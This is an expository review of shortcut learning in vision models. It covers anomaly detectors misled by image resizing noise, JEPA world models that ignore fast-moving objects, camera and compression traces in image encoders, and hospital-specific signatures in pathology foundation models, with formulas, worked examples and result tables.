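o(x) = −(1/γ) log [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²) ]

The score is close to the distance to the nearest training image when γ is large, and approaches the average distance to all training images when γ is small. Kauffmann and colleagues chose γ so that effectively about a quarter of the training images contributed to the score.

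PatchCore's score is that of the most unusual patch:

o(x) = maxₖ minⱼ ‖φₖ(x) − uⱼ‖

Here φₖ(x) is the list of features a pretrained network computes for patch k, and the uⱼ are patch features from flawless images. D2Neighbors, by contrast, adds up differences over the whole image.

D2Neighbors did surprisingly well for such a simple method, with an F1 score above 0.9 for five categories: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of defects found. Kauffmann and colleagues analysed only these five categories, so their results describe the detector where it seemed to work.

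### Dividing a score among frequencies

In heatmaps made with relevance propagation, most of the D2Neighbors score came from the defects, but a noticeable part came from the background. To find out what the detector was responding to there, Kauffmann and colleagues added a virtual layer in front of it. This layer converts the image into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, then back into pixels. The two steps cancel out, so the score stays the same, but relevance propagation can now divide it among frequencies as well as pixels. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies changes from one pixel to the next.

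If the vₖ are the patterns that make up the transform, the squared distance splits exactly:

‖x − u‖² = Σₖ (vₖ · (x − u))²

Suppose an image has only two pixels, which differ from the training image by 3 and 1. The squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. The transform replaces the two differences with (3 + 1)/√2 and (3 − 1)/√2, whose squares are 8 and 2. Overall brightness therefore accounts for 8 of the 10, and contrast between the two pixels for the other 2.

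In the product photographs, the background's contribution came mostly from high frequencies, which include random noise and the jagged edges left by crude resizing.

### Better resizing, more missed defects

Kauffmann and colleagues shrank the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels with nearest-neighbour interpolation. This method is fast, but it copies one original pixel for each new one and ignores the rest, so it does not smooth out noise. They then simulated a switch to resizing new images with antialiasing after the detector had gone into use. Antialiasing blends neighbouring pixels and gives a smoother, better picture. The table shows average F1 scores over the five categories.

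| Detector | Original resizing | Antialiased |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with an input blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with an input blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| D2Neighbors with absolute differences (ℓ₁) | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors with fourth powers (ℓ₄) | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore also lost accuracy, despite its pretrained features and its focus on the most unusual patch.

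The last two rows support the idea that small, widespread differences cause the fall in F1. A defective pixel that is off by 0.5 counts 10 times as much as a noisy pixel that is off by 0.05 with absolute differences, 100 times as much with squares and 10,000 times as much with fourth powers. F1 falls less as this ratio grows, by 0.19, 0.12 and 0.08 respectively.

### Why a cleaner image can hide a defect

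Removing noise can lead to missed defects, as an invented example shows. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every image contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two noisy values then has a variance of 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, so noise alone adds about 753 to the squared distance between two images. A defect that changes 1,200 values by 0.5 adds another 300, so the defective item scores about 1,053, above a threshold of 900. If the noise is removed and the threshold stays the same, the item scores only 300 and the defect is missed.

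If the new image has no noise, only the noise in the training images adds to the score, by about 376. The same defective item now scores about 676 and passes inspection.

The defect still adds 300, and a flawless item would now score only 376, so a new threshold of 500 would again separate defective items from flawless ones. In a case this simple, resetting the threshold on a few new images would be enough, provided someone noticed that the resizing had changed.

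Kauffmann and colleagues preferred a fix that left the thresholds unchanged, so they blurred the model's input images. In the example, suppose a blur cuts the noise in every image to a standard deviation of 0.01 without affecting the defect. Noise then adds only about 30 to the distance, and removing it from the new image lowers the defective item's score from 330 to 315. A real blur could also hide a hairline crack. F1 scores on the original images rose with the blur, so any loss of detail did not outweigh the benefit in the five categories, but it might in products with finer defects.

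### Other kinds of detector

An earlier paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), compared three types of detector. Kernel density estimation works much like D2Neighbors. An autoencoder's score is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. A deep one-class model passes the image through a pretrained network and measures how far the resulting features lie from a central point.

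MVTec-AD marks which pixels belong to each defect, so the team could check whether a detector's heatmap covered the right area. They defined a

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random defective item scores higher than a random flawless one. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the marked defect. A high Clever Hans score means the detector finds the defective items but its heatmaps largely miss the defects.

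| Detector | Product | Detection accuracy | Clever Hans score | Main area in an example heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Wood | 94.7% | 62.6 | The grain, though the defect was a set of small holes |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0% | 69.1 | Fine detail near the rim, though the defect was a large contamination in the centre |
| Deep one-class | Zipper | 92.4% | 74.9 | The border of the fabric, though the defect was an opening in the zip |

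Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues trace each failure to the detector's structure. Images have so many pixels that the distances from one image to another become nearly equal, and the soft minimum in kernel density estimation becomes almost an average. The score is then roughly ‖x − x̄‖² plus a constant, where x̄ is the average flawless image. A plank with strong grain differs a lot from the average plank, so the grain dominates its score.

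This approximation may also explain some odd results on MNIST-C, a set of artificially damaged handwritten digits. Kernel density estimation detected one kind of blur with 8.0% accuracy and another with 8.1%, where random guessing would give 50%. It almost always rated the blurred digits as more normal than the clean ones, probably because blurring brings an image closer to the average. The lower scores of the antialiased product photographs are consistent with this explanation.

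The autoencoder went wrong on the bottle because it could rebuild the contamination more easily than some normal detail near the rim. In the deep one-class model, the pretrained network had probably compressed some of the features where a defect might appear.

The Clever Hans score is only a rough guide to whether a detector will fail. When a digit was damaged with stripes, the deep one-class model responded to the stripes' edges and ignored their uniform interior. Its Clever Hans score for this class was 59.7, even though the edges are part of the damage. The resizing test is better evidence of harm because it measures how many defects the detector misses when conditions change.

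Averaging the standardised scores of all three detectors reduced the Clever Hans effect compared with the deep model, but also lowered detection accuracy on MVTec-AD. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues rank the combination first on both measures together. A factory that expects its images to stay the same might reasonably prefer the deep model.

### A moving dot on a noisy background

D2Neighbors compares every pixel, so it cannot exclude noise. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model often trained on video, an encoder turns each frame into a representation, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the next frame's representation from the current one. The encoder also produces the target of the prediction, so unlike D2Neighbors, it can leave out details that are hard to predict.

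Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, tested whether JEPAs ignore noise. They made 17-frame videos of a dot moving around a square and gave the predictor the dot's movements as actions. The background noise either changed in every frame or stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos. After training the models, they used a linear probe to predict the dot's position from the representations.

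The JEPAs located the dot well when the noise changed from frame to frame, but failed when the noise was fixed. A model trained to reconstruct the frames still located the dot in fixed noise, as long as the brightest noise was no more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot. Sobal and colleagues tried 100 random settings for each type and level of noise, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the JEPAs' failure.

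One of the JEPAs used the VICReg loss, which has three terms: the prediction error, a penalty on outputs that vary too little across a batch of videos, and a penalty on outputs that are correlated with one another. If the noise is the same in every frame of a video, the encoder can make all three terms zero by copying the values of some background pixels and ignoring the dot. The prediction error is zero because the predictor only has to repeat its input. The outputs vary across the batch because each video has its own noise, and they are uncorrelated because the noise in each pixel is independent. Learning about the dot therefore cannot lower the loss.

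A JEPA trained with SimCLR's contrastive loss has the same weakness, because the fixed background identifies a video just as the random bits shared by two views identified a photograph.

### Three dots

Background noise covers the whole frame, so it might make other features hard to detect. Sobal and colleagues therefore ran another test with three dots in separate colour channels and no noise. The actions controlled one dot, another moved unpredictably, and the third stayed still. Each model was given the first frame and the actions, and had to predict the rest. The table gives the probe's error as a fraction of the square's width.

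| Training method | Controlled dot | Unpredictable dot | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Trained on the dots' positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

The VICReg version located the controlled dot less accurately than an untrained network did. Inverse dynamics, which trains the encoder to work out the action from two consecutive frames, instead failed to encode the still dot, because no action affected it.

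Sobal and colleagues conclude that both JEPAs captured only the still dot, but the SimCLR version's results don't quite fit that conclusion. Its error on the unpredictable dot was close to that of the network trained on positions, which suggests that it retained roughly where the dot began. Its error on the controlled dot was no lower, so it seems to have made little use of the actions.

A preference for slow features can be useful. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* that early methods such as slow feature analysis deliberately looked for representations that change little between frames. Such representations help identify which object is in view, since an object usually stays the same while its pixels change, but they are poor for predicting where the object is going. Sobal and colleagues suggest that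 a model trained on dashcam videos might represent cloud patterns and neglect other traffic, but this was a guess, since they had tested only toy videos and two losses.

### The score and the ball in Pong

Four years later, in *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in LeWorldModel, a recent JEPA for planning actions. They trained it on the video game Pong and used probes to look for the ball, the bats and the score. On their measure, an error of 0 is perfect and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

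In Pong, LeWorldModel with default settings had an error of 0.003 for the slowly changing score but about 1 for both the ball and the bats. An untrained network had an error of only 0.143 for the ball, so training had removed information that was there at the start. Tuning helped a great deal, although the error for the ball was still 0.163. Tuning made almost no difference in a golf game with more moving parts.

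In a third game, a dinosaur jumps over cactuses. The error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training, then climbed back to 1. The training loss did not reflect this. LeWorldModel has a safeguard that makes representations vary across a batch, but features that differ between games and stay fixed within each one can satisfy it. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) also reports that such safeguards can prevent collapse but still leave the physical state poorly represented, particularly in fast-moving scenes.

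Losing moving features also worsens planning. Karmann and colleagues replaced the plain backgrounds of four control tasks with wood grain that stayed fixed during each attempt. LeWorldModel succeeded in 20.4% of attempts on average, compared with 77.2% for a version that also learned to predict actions from changes in the representation.

Their own remedy, MotionJEPA, raised the average to 81.8%. It subtracts each frame from the next, which cancels anything that has not moved, and encodes the resulting difference image. The main encoder's representations of the two frames must contain enough information to predict this encoding. Sobal and colleagues had suggested using difference images as the model's input, but warned that this would discard useful backgrounds. MotionJEPA uses difference images only as a training target, so the main encoder still sees the whole frame. In Pong, its errors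 for the ball, bats and score were all 0.005 or less.

### When unpredictable features matter

Ignoring changing noise usually helps a method, but can also make it discard unpredictable features that matter. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested a randomly changing cue that determined which action earned a reward. Four predictive methods trained without the reward lost the cue, and a linear probe recovered it only about 51% of the time, close to chance. Adding the reward to training raised this to 100%. Reconstruction also kept the cue, along with all the irrelevant features.

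Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that earlier accounts go wrong by judging each feature separately. According to their analysis, an ideally trained JEPA keeps the set of features S that maximises

I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S))

among the sets that fit its representation. Yₜ(S) stands for the current values of the features in S, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that the current values reveal about the next ones.

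Suppose a traffic light changes at random between red and green, and a cyclist's next move always follows the light's current colour. Neither the light's current colour nor the cyclist's current move helps to predict its own next value. Together they provide one bit of information about what happens next, because the light predicts the cyclist's next move. An unpredictable feature can therefore be worth keeping if it helps to predict another feature. Pendharkar's cue did not help to predict anything else in the frames, so the theory also explains why the encoders dropped it.

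Levy and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of small photographs with a simulated light. At each step, one of the two photographs changed. The more often the light determined which photograph changed, the better a probe could read the light from the representation, even though the light's next colour remained random.

Fixed noise remains a problem under the theory. Encoding the light and the cyclist takes two bits and provides one bit of prediction, whereas encoding two bits of fixed background provides two. Levy and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain the Enigma Team's result that a small pattern added to the frames took up most of the representation when it stayed fixed, but not when it changed at every step.

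Their experiments used representations of only three numbers, to force features to compete for space. LeWorldModel used 192 numbers to represent a Pong game whose state can be described with six, and its representation still left out the ball. A larger representation therefore does not guarantee that fast-moving features are kept.

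## Camera and compression traces in image encoders

The wood-grain backgrounds that misled LeWorldModel were easy to see, but digital photographs also carry traces that people rarely notice. The lens, sensor and camera software leave these traces, as does any program that later compresses or resizes the file. They have little to do with what a photograph shows, but they can bring the representations of two photographs closer together.

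In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025, revised April 2026), Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues looked for camera and compression traces in 47 encoders: 24 image-text models, 11 networks trained with labels and 12 self-supervised ones. The image-text models were versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The self-supervised group included DINO and DINOv2, which learn to give matching outputs for different views of the same image.

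### Reading the processing from a representation

Ramos and colleagues processed ImageNet photographs in known ways and tested whether a linear probe could tell which setting they had used. For JPEG compression there were six settings: quality levels of 75, 85 and 95, each with colour stored at full or reduced resolution. For resizing, they halved the width and height, doubled them or left them alone. They sharpened images with the formula

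sharpened image = α × image + (1 − α) × blurred image

where α was 1, 2 or 4. At α = 1 nothing changes. A pixel with a brightness of 0.6 and a blurred value of 0.5 becomes 0.7 at α = 2 and 0.9 at α = 4, so it stands out more from its surroundings.

Each training image got a random setting, so the object in the picture did not help predict the setting. With some image-text models, the probe still identified the JPEG, sharpening and resizing settings with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% by chance for JPEG and 33% for the other two. It identified the interpolation method used in resizing less accurately, but still well above chance with the best models.

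Self-supervised encoders generally did worst. Networks trained with labels varied, but those with the ConvNeXt architecture, a modern convolutional design, did well. The best image-text model also used ConvNeXt, so architecture seems to matter as well as training method.

### Hiding the photograph to test for the camera

The camera that took an existing photograph can't be changed, so the team collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their Exif data, the record a camera stores in each file. They included at most ten photographs per photographer per month, and no photographer appeared in both the training and test sets for the probes.

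Camera settings depend on the subject. Ramos, Stojnic and colleagues warn in *FlickrExif*, the notes that accompany the photographs, that night-time pictures may have higher ISO values, which means the sensor was set to be more sensitive to light. A probe could then predict the ISO value by recognising night scenes, without using any trace of the sensor.

To prevent this, the team covered the centre of each photograph before computing its representation. They covered 90% of the image in the conference paper and 95% in the revision, which leaves a border about three pixels wide on a 224 by 224 pixel image. With 90% covered, the encoders' accuracy on ImageNet classes had already dropped almost to chance. Probes predicted camera settings better when less of the image was covered, which suggests that the subject contains some information about those settings.

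With 90% of each image covered, probes on most image-text models could still tell smartphone photographs from those taken with other cameras with over 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for SigLIP, the self-supervised encoders and most of the networks trained with labels. The mask may not remove every clue, since the border of a night photograph is also dark. This darkness could help a probe predict ISO or exposure, but it is a less likely explanation for the smartphone result.

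Ramos and colleagues tested whether camera type also helps to organise the representation by looking at each photograph's ten nearest neighbours. In the revised paper, 70.0% of the neighbours shared the photograph's camera type for CLIP ViT-L/14@336, a large version of CLIP, compared with 54.1% for DINOv2. The figure would be about 50% if the camera made no difference and both types were equally common.

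The photographs in this test were not masked, so some of CLIP's 70% may come from people using phones and other cameras for different subjects. DINOv2 also represents subjects well, so differences in subject are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Not every image-text model differs so clearly from the self-supervised ones. In the conference version, a SigLIP model scored 58.6% and an older DINO model 58.0%.

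### Changing which images share the processing

A camera or compression trace can change an image's nearest neighbours without changing the class predicted from them. To measure the effect on classification, Ramos and colleagues ran a paired test in which they processed the same training images in two ways for each test photograph. In one condition, only the images of the correct class had the same processing as the test photograph. In the other, only the images of the wrong classes did.

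The classifier then chose each image's class based on its nearest neighbours, using ten for ImageNet. The images show the same things in both conditions, so the difference in accuracy measures how much processing affects which images are nearest neighbours.

In a hypothetical example, a test photograph has a similarity of 0.50 to an image of the correct class and 0.46 to an image of a wrong class, and shared processing adds 0.06.

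| Images that share the test photograph's processing | Correct class | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Only the correct class | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Only the wrong class | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The wrong image ranks first only in the last row. Robustness tests usually process all the test images differently from all the training images, as in the second row, where the order stays the same. A model can therefore pass these tests and still be sensitive to processing. Ramos and colleagues found that accuracy in the usual test was typically only slightly below the baseline, while the paired test showed large gaps for some encoders.

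JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation method mattered little. Image-text models were the most affected and self-supervised models the least. For one photograph and an image-text ConvNeXt, 40% of the ten nearest neighbours had the correct class when all images had the same compression. This rose to 80% when only images of the correct class shared the photograph's compression, and fell to 20% when only images of the wrong classes did. Ramos and colleagues chose this example from one of the most affected models, so it does not show the typical size of the effect.

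The paired test is also an extreme case, because compression separates the correct class from the others perfectly. When the training images had random settings, accuracy was again only slightly below the baseline. The risk is greatest when a class comes mostly from one source, as in the merged chest X-ray collection, where every COVID-positive image came from GitHub.

### The same scene from two cameras

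A paired test of the camera's effect needs two photographs of the same thing. Ramos and colleagues took 730 such pairs, which they call PairCams. Each pair has one photograph from a smartphone released in 2018 or later and one from a digital camera released in 2014 or earlier. They kept the angle the same within each pair, turned off the flash and used automatic exposure and white balance.

Each pair of photographs showed the same subject, taken with two different types of camera. Given one photograph (the query), the encoder had to find the other (the target) among photographs of other subjects. In one condition, the photographs of other subjects were taken with the target's type of camera. In the other, they were taken with the query's type, so only the right answer differed from the query in camera type.

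All 47 encoders did worse in the second condition. A model could rank the right photograph first almost every time when the wrong answers came from a different type of camera than the query, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type. Image-text models again had the largest drops, and self-supervised models the smallest.

The fall is striking because the correct match shows the same scene from the same angle, which should make it easy to find. But phones and older cameras can differ visibly in colour, contrast and sharpness, and the encoders may have responded to those differences, so PairCams does not isolate invisible traces. The test still shows that camera type can outweigh the subject of a picture, whichever property is responsible.

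### A partial explanation from augmentation

Self-supervised training usually distorts colours and blurs images, while CLIP's training does much less of this. Ramos and colleagues suspected that these distortions prevent an encoder from relying on fine traces, much as blurring the input protected D2Neighbors from the switch to antialiased images.

They tested this by training CLIP models with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur, both from scratch and from a model already trained on LAION-2B. The augmentations greatly reduced both a probe's accuracy at identifying the processing and the effect of processing on classification. Their effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent.

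Some SigLIP models don't fit this explanation well, because they train without heavy augmentation yet encode less information about JPEG compression than other image-text models do. The experiment shows how to make an encoder rely less on the traces, but not why the traces were useful to it during training.

### Measuring the link between metadata and content

In August 2026, Stojnić and colleagues proposed that the traces become useful when they correlate with what the images show. If many photographs of birds come from cameras with long lenses, a trace of the lens helps predict the word "bird". They use "metadata" to mean the processing and camera settings, even when the encoder receives only the pixels and has to infer those settings from them.

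They measured the correlation with Cramér's V, a statistic for the association between two sets of categories. It compares the number of images O observed in each combination of class and metadata label with the number E expected if the two were unrelated:

V = √[χ² / (n · min(r − 1, c − 1))], where χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here n is the number of images, r the number of classes and c the number of metadata labels. V is 0 when class and metadata label are unrelated and 1 when their association is as strong as possible.

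Suppose a collection has 50 images of cats and 50 of dogs, and 30 of the cat images but only 20 of the dog images have high-quality compression. The expected count for each of the four combinations of animal and compression quality is 25, and every actual count is off by 5, so χ² = 4 × 25/25 = 4 and V = √(4/100) = 0.2.

For ImageNet, the values were only 0.047 and 0.067. With 1,000 classes and roughly 1.28 million training images, random variation alone would give an uncorrected V of about 0.03 for unrelated labels. The natural correlations in ImageNet therefore look weak, and they are not enough by themselves to show that metadata affected training.

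### Training on controlled correlations

Stojnić and colleagues then deliberately strengthened the correlation. They used 22 JPEG labels, combining 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour, and linked each ImageNet class to one of them. They varied the share of images that had their class's JPEG label, gave the rest random JPEG labels, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version.

With 1,000 classes and 22 JPEG labels, about 45 classes share each label. When every image follows the rule, a model can use the label to narrow the choice from 1,000 classes to about 45, which removes about 45% of the loss from random guessing (ln 22 out of ln 1,000). The model has to use the picture itself to reduce the remaining 55%, whereas the ten-bit tag could nearly satisfy SimCLR's loss on its own.

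It still had a strong effect. The more often images followed the rule, the more metadata the representations contained and the more it interfered with classification. Recognition got worse when the test images no longer followed the training pattern. At full correlation, a t-SNE map showed two classes almost completely mixed, with images separated by compression instead.

The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and camera settings, although the experiment manipulated only compression. This suggests they came to rely on fine pixel patterns in general. Stojnić and colleagues found similar results with vision transformers and when they linked classes to resizing instead of compression.

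When a network trained on ordinary ImageNet was probed layer by layer, metadata was easiest to read about halfway through and harder to read in the deeper layers. When metadata correlated strongly with class in the training data, it kept getting easier to read up to the last layer. The early layers pick up fine traces in either case, but the later layers discard them only if they don't help to predict the class.

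One result fits the correlation account less well. A network trained on images from Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality compression, was about as sensitive to metadata as one trained on real photographs. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion had reproduced traces from its own training data, along with their correlations with particular subjects. Some sensitivity may also develop without any correlation, because networks learn to detect fine detail.

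### Captions and cameras in LAION

The ImageNet networks in these experiments learned from labels, so they provide only indirect evidence about learning without labels. Stojnić and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by training CLIP models. They sorted captions from Re-LAION-2B, a newer release of the LAION-2B collection, into 6,238 topics. They then chose three subsets in which the association between topic and camera metadata was strong (V = 0.396), typical (0.255) or weak (0.166), and trained CLIP models on each.

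When the association was stronger, metadata distracted the models more and they recognised objects less accurately; when it was weaker, the reverse happened. The pattern held for a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt. The three subsets covered the topics in broadly similar proportions, so differences in subject matter probably do not explain the pattern.

The linear probe results were less conclusive about whether stronger associations made the metadata easier to decode from the representations. The experiment is therefore evidence that metadata came to organise the representations more strongly, but weaker evidence that the representations contained more metadata.

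The LAION values are much higher than ImageNet's, but the two are hard to compare because they involve different metadata and because random variation can raise V considerably when there are thousands of topics. OpenAI has not released CLIP's original training data, so outsiders cannot measure the association in it.

Self-supervised encoders are less sensitive to camera and compression traces, which Stojnić and colleagues attribute to the lack of captions or labels to predict. These encoders can still pick up the traces, because two views of one photograph share those of its camera and file, which can help to match them. Researchers dispute whether the data or the training method causes such groupings, and in these experiments both seem to contribute.

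### Removing the traces

The first of two remedies the same study tested was adding augmentations during training. Blur alone made a ResNet-50 noticeably less sensitive to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera settings. Combining blur with colour jitter (random changes of colour) and greyscale conversion reduced both sensitivities. DINOv2's training uses this combination, which may help explain its low sensitivity.

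The other remedy works on a finished encoder. It adds a linear layer f, which transforms each representation x, and a classifier h, which tries to identify the JPEG setting from the result. Training alternates between the two. The classifier learns to identify the setting, and then the layer learns to defeat the classifier by minimising the average of

−α log σ(f(x)·x/τ) − β log[1 − σ(f(x)·f(x′)/τ)] + γ KL(uniform ‖ h(f(x)))

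where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and x′ is another image with the same JPEG setting. The α term keeps the new representation close to the old one. The β term pushes apart images with the same setting, and the γ term makes the classifier's answer as close as possible to equal odds for every setting.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Distraction is the gap, in percentage points, between the two conditions of the paired test (for the camera, the PairCams test).

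| Measure | No remedy | Augmentation | Linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting identified | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Resizing identified | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Camera make identified | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Distraction by JPEG | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
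| Object recognition | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The linear layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and to the camera. This is a practical advantage over LEACE, the method that erased the source of documents. Unlike LEACE, however, the layer left much of the information it targeted, so a probe could still identify the JPEG setting with accuracy well above the 17% expected from guessing.

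Using both remedies lowered this network's object recognition accuracy by 1.7 points. For a user whose images all come from one camera and one processing pipeline, that loss may outweigh the benefit. On larger pretrained encoders, the linear layer left accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly.

The benefit may be greater on unfamiliar images. Augmentation raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions of objects. These gains are weak evidence that camera traces were the problem, because training on greyscale and recoloured images could help with drawings for other reasons. The linear layer also helped many pretrained encoders on such images, especially the most sensitive ones, but sometimes made DINOv2 worse.

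### Traces that help to detect generated images

An encoder that ignores fine pixel patterns may be less useful for detecting AI-generated images. Stojnić and colleagues tested this with a detector that labels an image "real" or "generated" according to its nearest neighbour. With a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, the detector averaged 57.3% over 19 test sets, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Networks trained on images whose JPEG settings were strongly linked to their class did noticeably better.

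*Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) offers some independent support. Its detector performed much worse with DINOv2 and DINOv3 than with CLIP, and the paper suggests this is because DINO's training makes the encoders insensitive to small local changes.

Other detectors of AI-generated images seem to rely on something other than camera and compression traces. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that a detector built on DINOv3 and trained on images from a single generator also recognised images from other diffusion models. It contrasts such detectors with conventional ones, which often fail after ordinary post-processing because they depend on fragile traces. According to *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026), CLIP groups real photographs closely together and most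 generated images fall outside the group, so a detector would not need to look for any particular low-level artefact.

A real photograph passed through a diffusion model's autoencoder is a useful test case because it keeps its content but picks up some of the generator's fine traces. *Déjà VAE* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes on the final layers of recent encoders, including DINOv3, matched specialised detectors on standard benchmarks but were "essentially blind" to such photographs. Those probes evidently made little use of the autoencoder's traces. The detector in *Déjà VAE* uses the encoder's intermediate layers instead. This fits the ResNet-50 results, where fine traces were easier to read halfway through the network than at the end.

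## Hospital signatures in pathology models

In tests on ordinary photographs, encoders trained with DINO and its successors were among the least sensitive to differences in camera and compression. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues note in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) that most recent encoders for pathology, the study of diseased tissue, use the same family of training methods. But many of these encoders place images from the same hospital close together, even when the tissue comes from different organs.

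### How a laboratory marks a slide

A pathology laboratory preserves a tissue sample, cuts it into thin sections and stains them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue or purple and most other material pink. A scanner records each slide as an image. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) lists tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as sources of variation unrelated to biology. Staining alone varies enough between laboratories that Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, call models' sensitivity to this variation a major barrier to their use. Each hospital has its own routine, so these differences tend to occur together and can identify the hospital, much as printed marks identified the source of a chest X-ray.

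The scanner can contribute strongly to a hospital's signature. Camelyon is a collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch centres, three of which used the same model of scanner, while the other two each used a different one. When Filiot and colleagues mapped the Phikon-v2 encoder's representations of these slides, the three centres with the same scanner formed one cluster, and the other two formed separate clusters.

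The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of tissue from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that TCGA digitised its slides through a central programme. Differences between its contributors are therefore more likely to come from tissue preparation and staining than from scanners.

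### Neighbours from the same centre

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public encoders on TCGA slides from five cancer types (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five contributing centres. Of the 25 combinations of cancer type and centre, 20 were available. The researchers took ten slides from each available combination and ten small patches from each slide, which gave 2,000 patches. Each cancer type came from a different organ, so an encoder could tell the types apart by recognising the organ.

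They then looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch and defined a robustness index:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts run over all the patches. A neighbour that shares both properties counts in both.

The table shows the index for four of the encoders, together with the accuracy of a linear probe for cancer type and for centre.

| Encoder | Robustness index | Cancer type | Centre |
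|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2, compared with 0.93 for its predecessor, Virchow. Phikon-v2, however, scored lower than its predecessor, Phikon. Although the centre did not dominate Virchow2's nearest neighbours, a linear probe on the shorter of the model's two representations identified the centre more accurately (95.7%) than the cancer type (78.6%).

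De Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When the classifier was wrong, they could identify which neighbours had led to the wrong answer. They limited this test to breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied in equal numbers, so 20% of the misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre if the centre made no difference. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre. They call such patches same-centre confounders.

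### What a score of 1 means

An index of 1 sounds like a balance between biology and centre, but a representation made of random numbers would also score 1 on this dataset. Breast and colon cancer each account for 5 of the 20 combinations, stomach cancer for 4, and liver and lung cancer for 3 each. The chance that two random patches share a cancer type is therefore

(5² + 5² + 4² + 3² + 3²) / 20² = 84/400 = 0.21

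The five centres supplied 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3 cancer types, so the chance of sharing a centre is also 0.21. The ratio alone cannot distinguish an encoder that captures both properties well from one that captures neither, but de Jong and colleagues' probes can, because they test each property separately. De Jong and colleagues also tested an encoder trained on a small set of images of one tissue. It responded more weakly to both the centre and biology, and the probes identified the centre in 69.2% of cases and the cancer type in only 48.6%.

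Neighbours that share both properties also push the index towards 1. Suppose a patch has 50 neighbours: 30 share both its cancer type and its centre, 5 share only the cancer type, 10 share only the centre and 5 share neither. The index is 35/40, or 0.875, which looks close to balanced. But only the 15 neighbours that share exactly one property can separate the two influences, and 10 of those share the centre.

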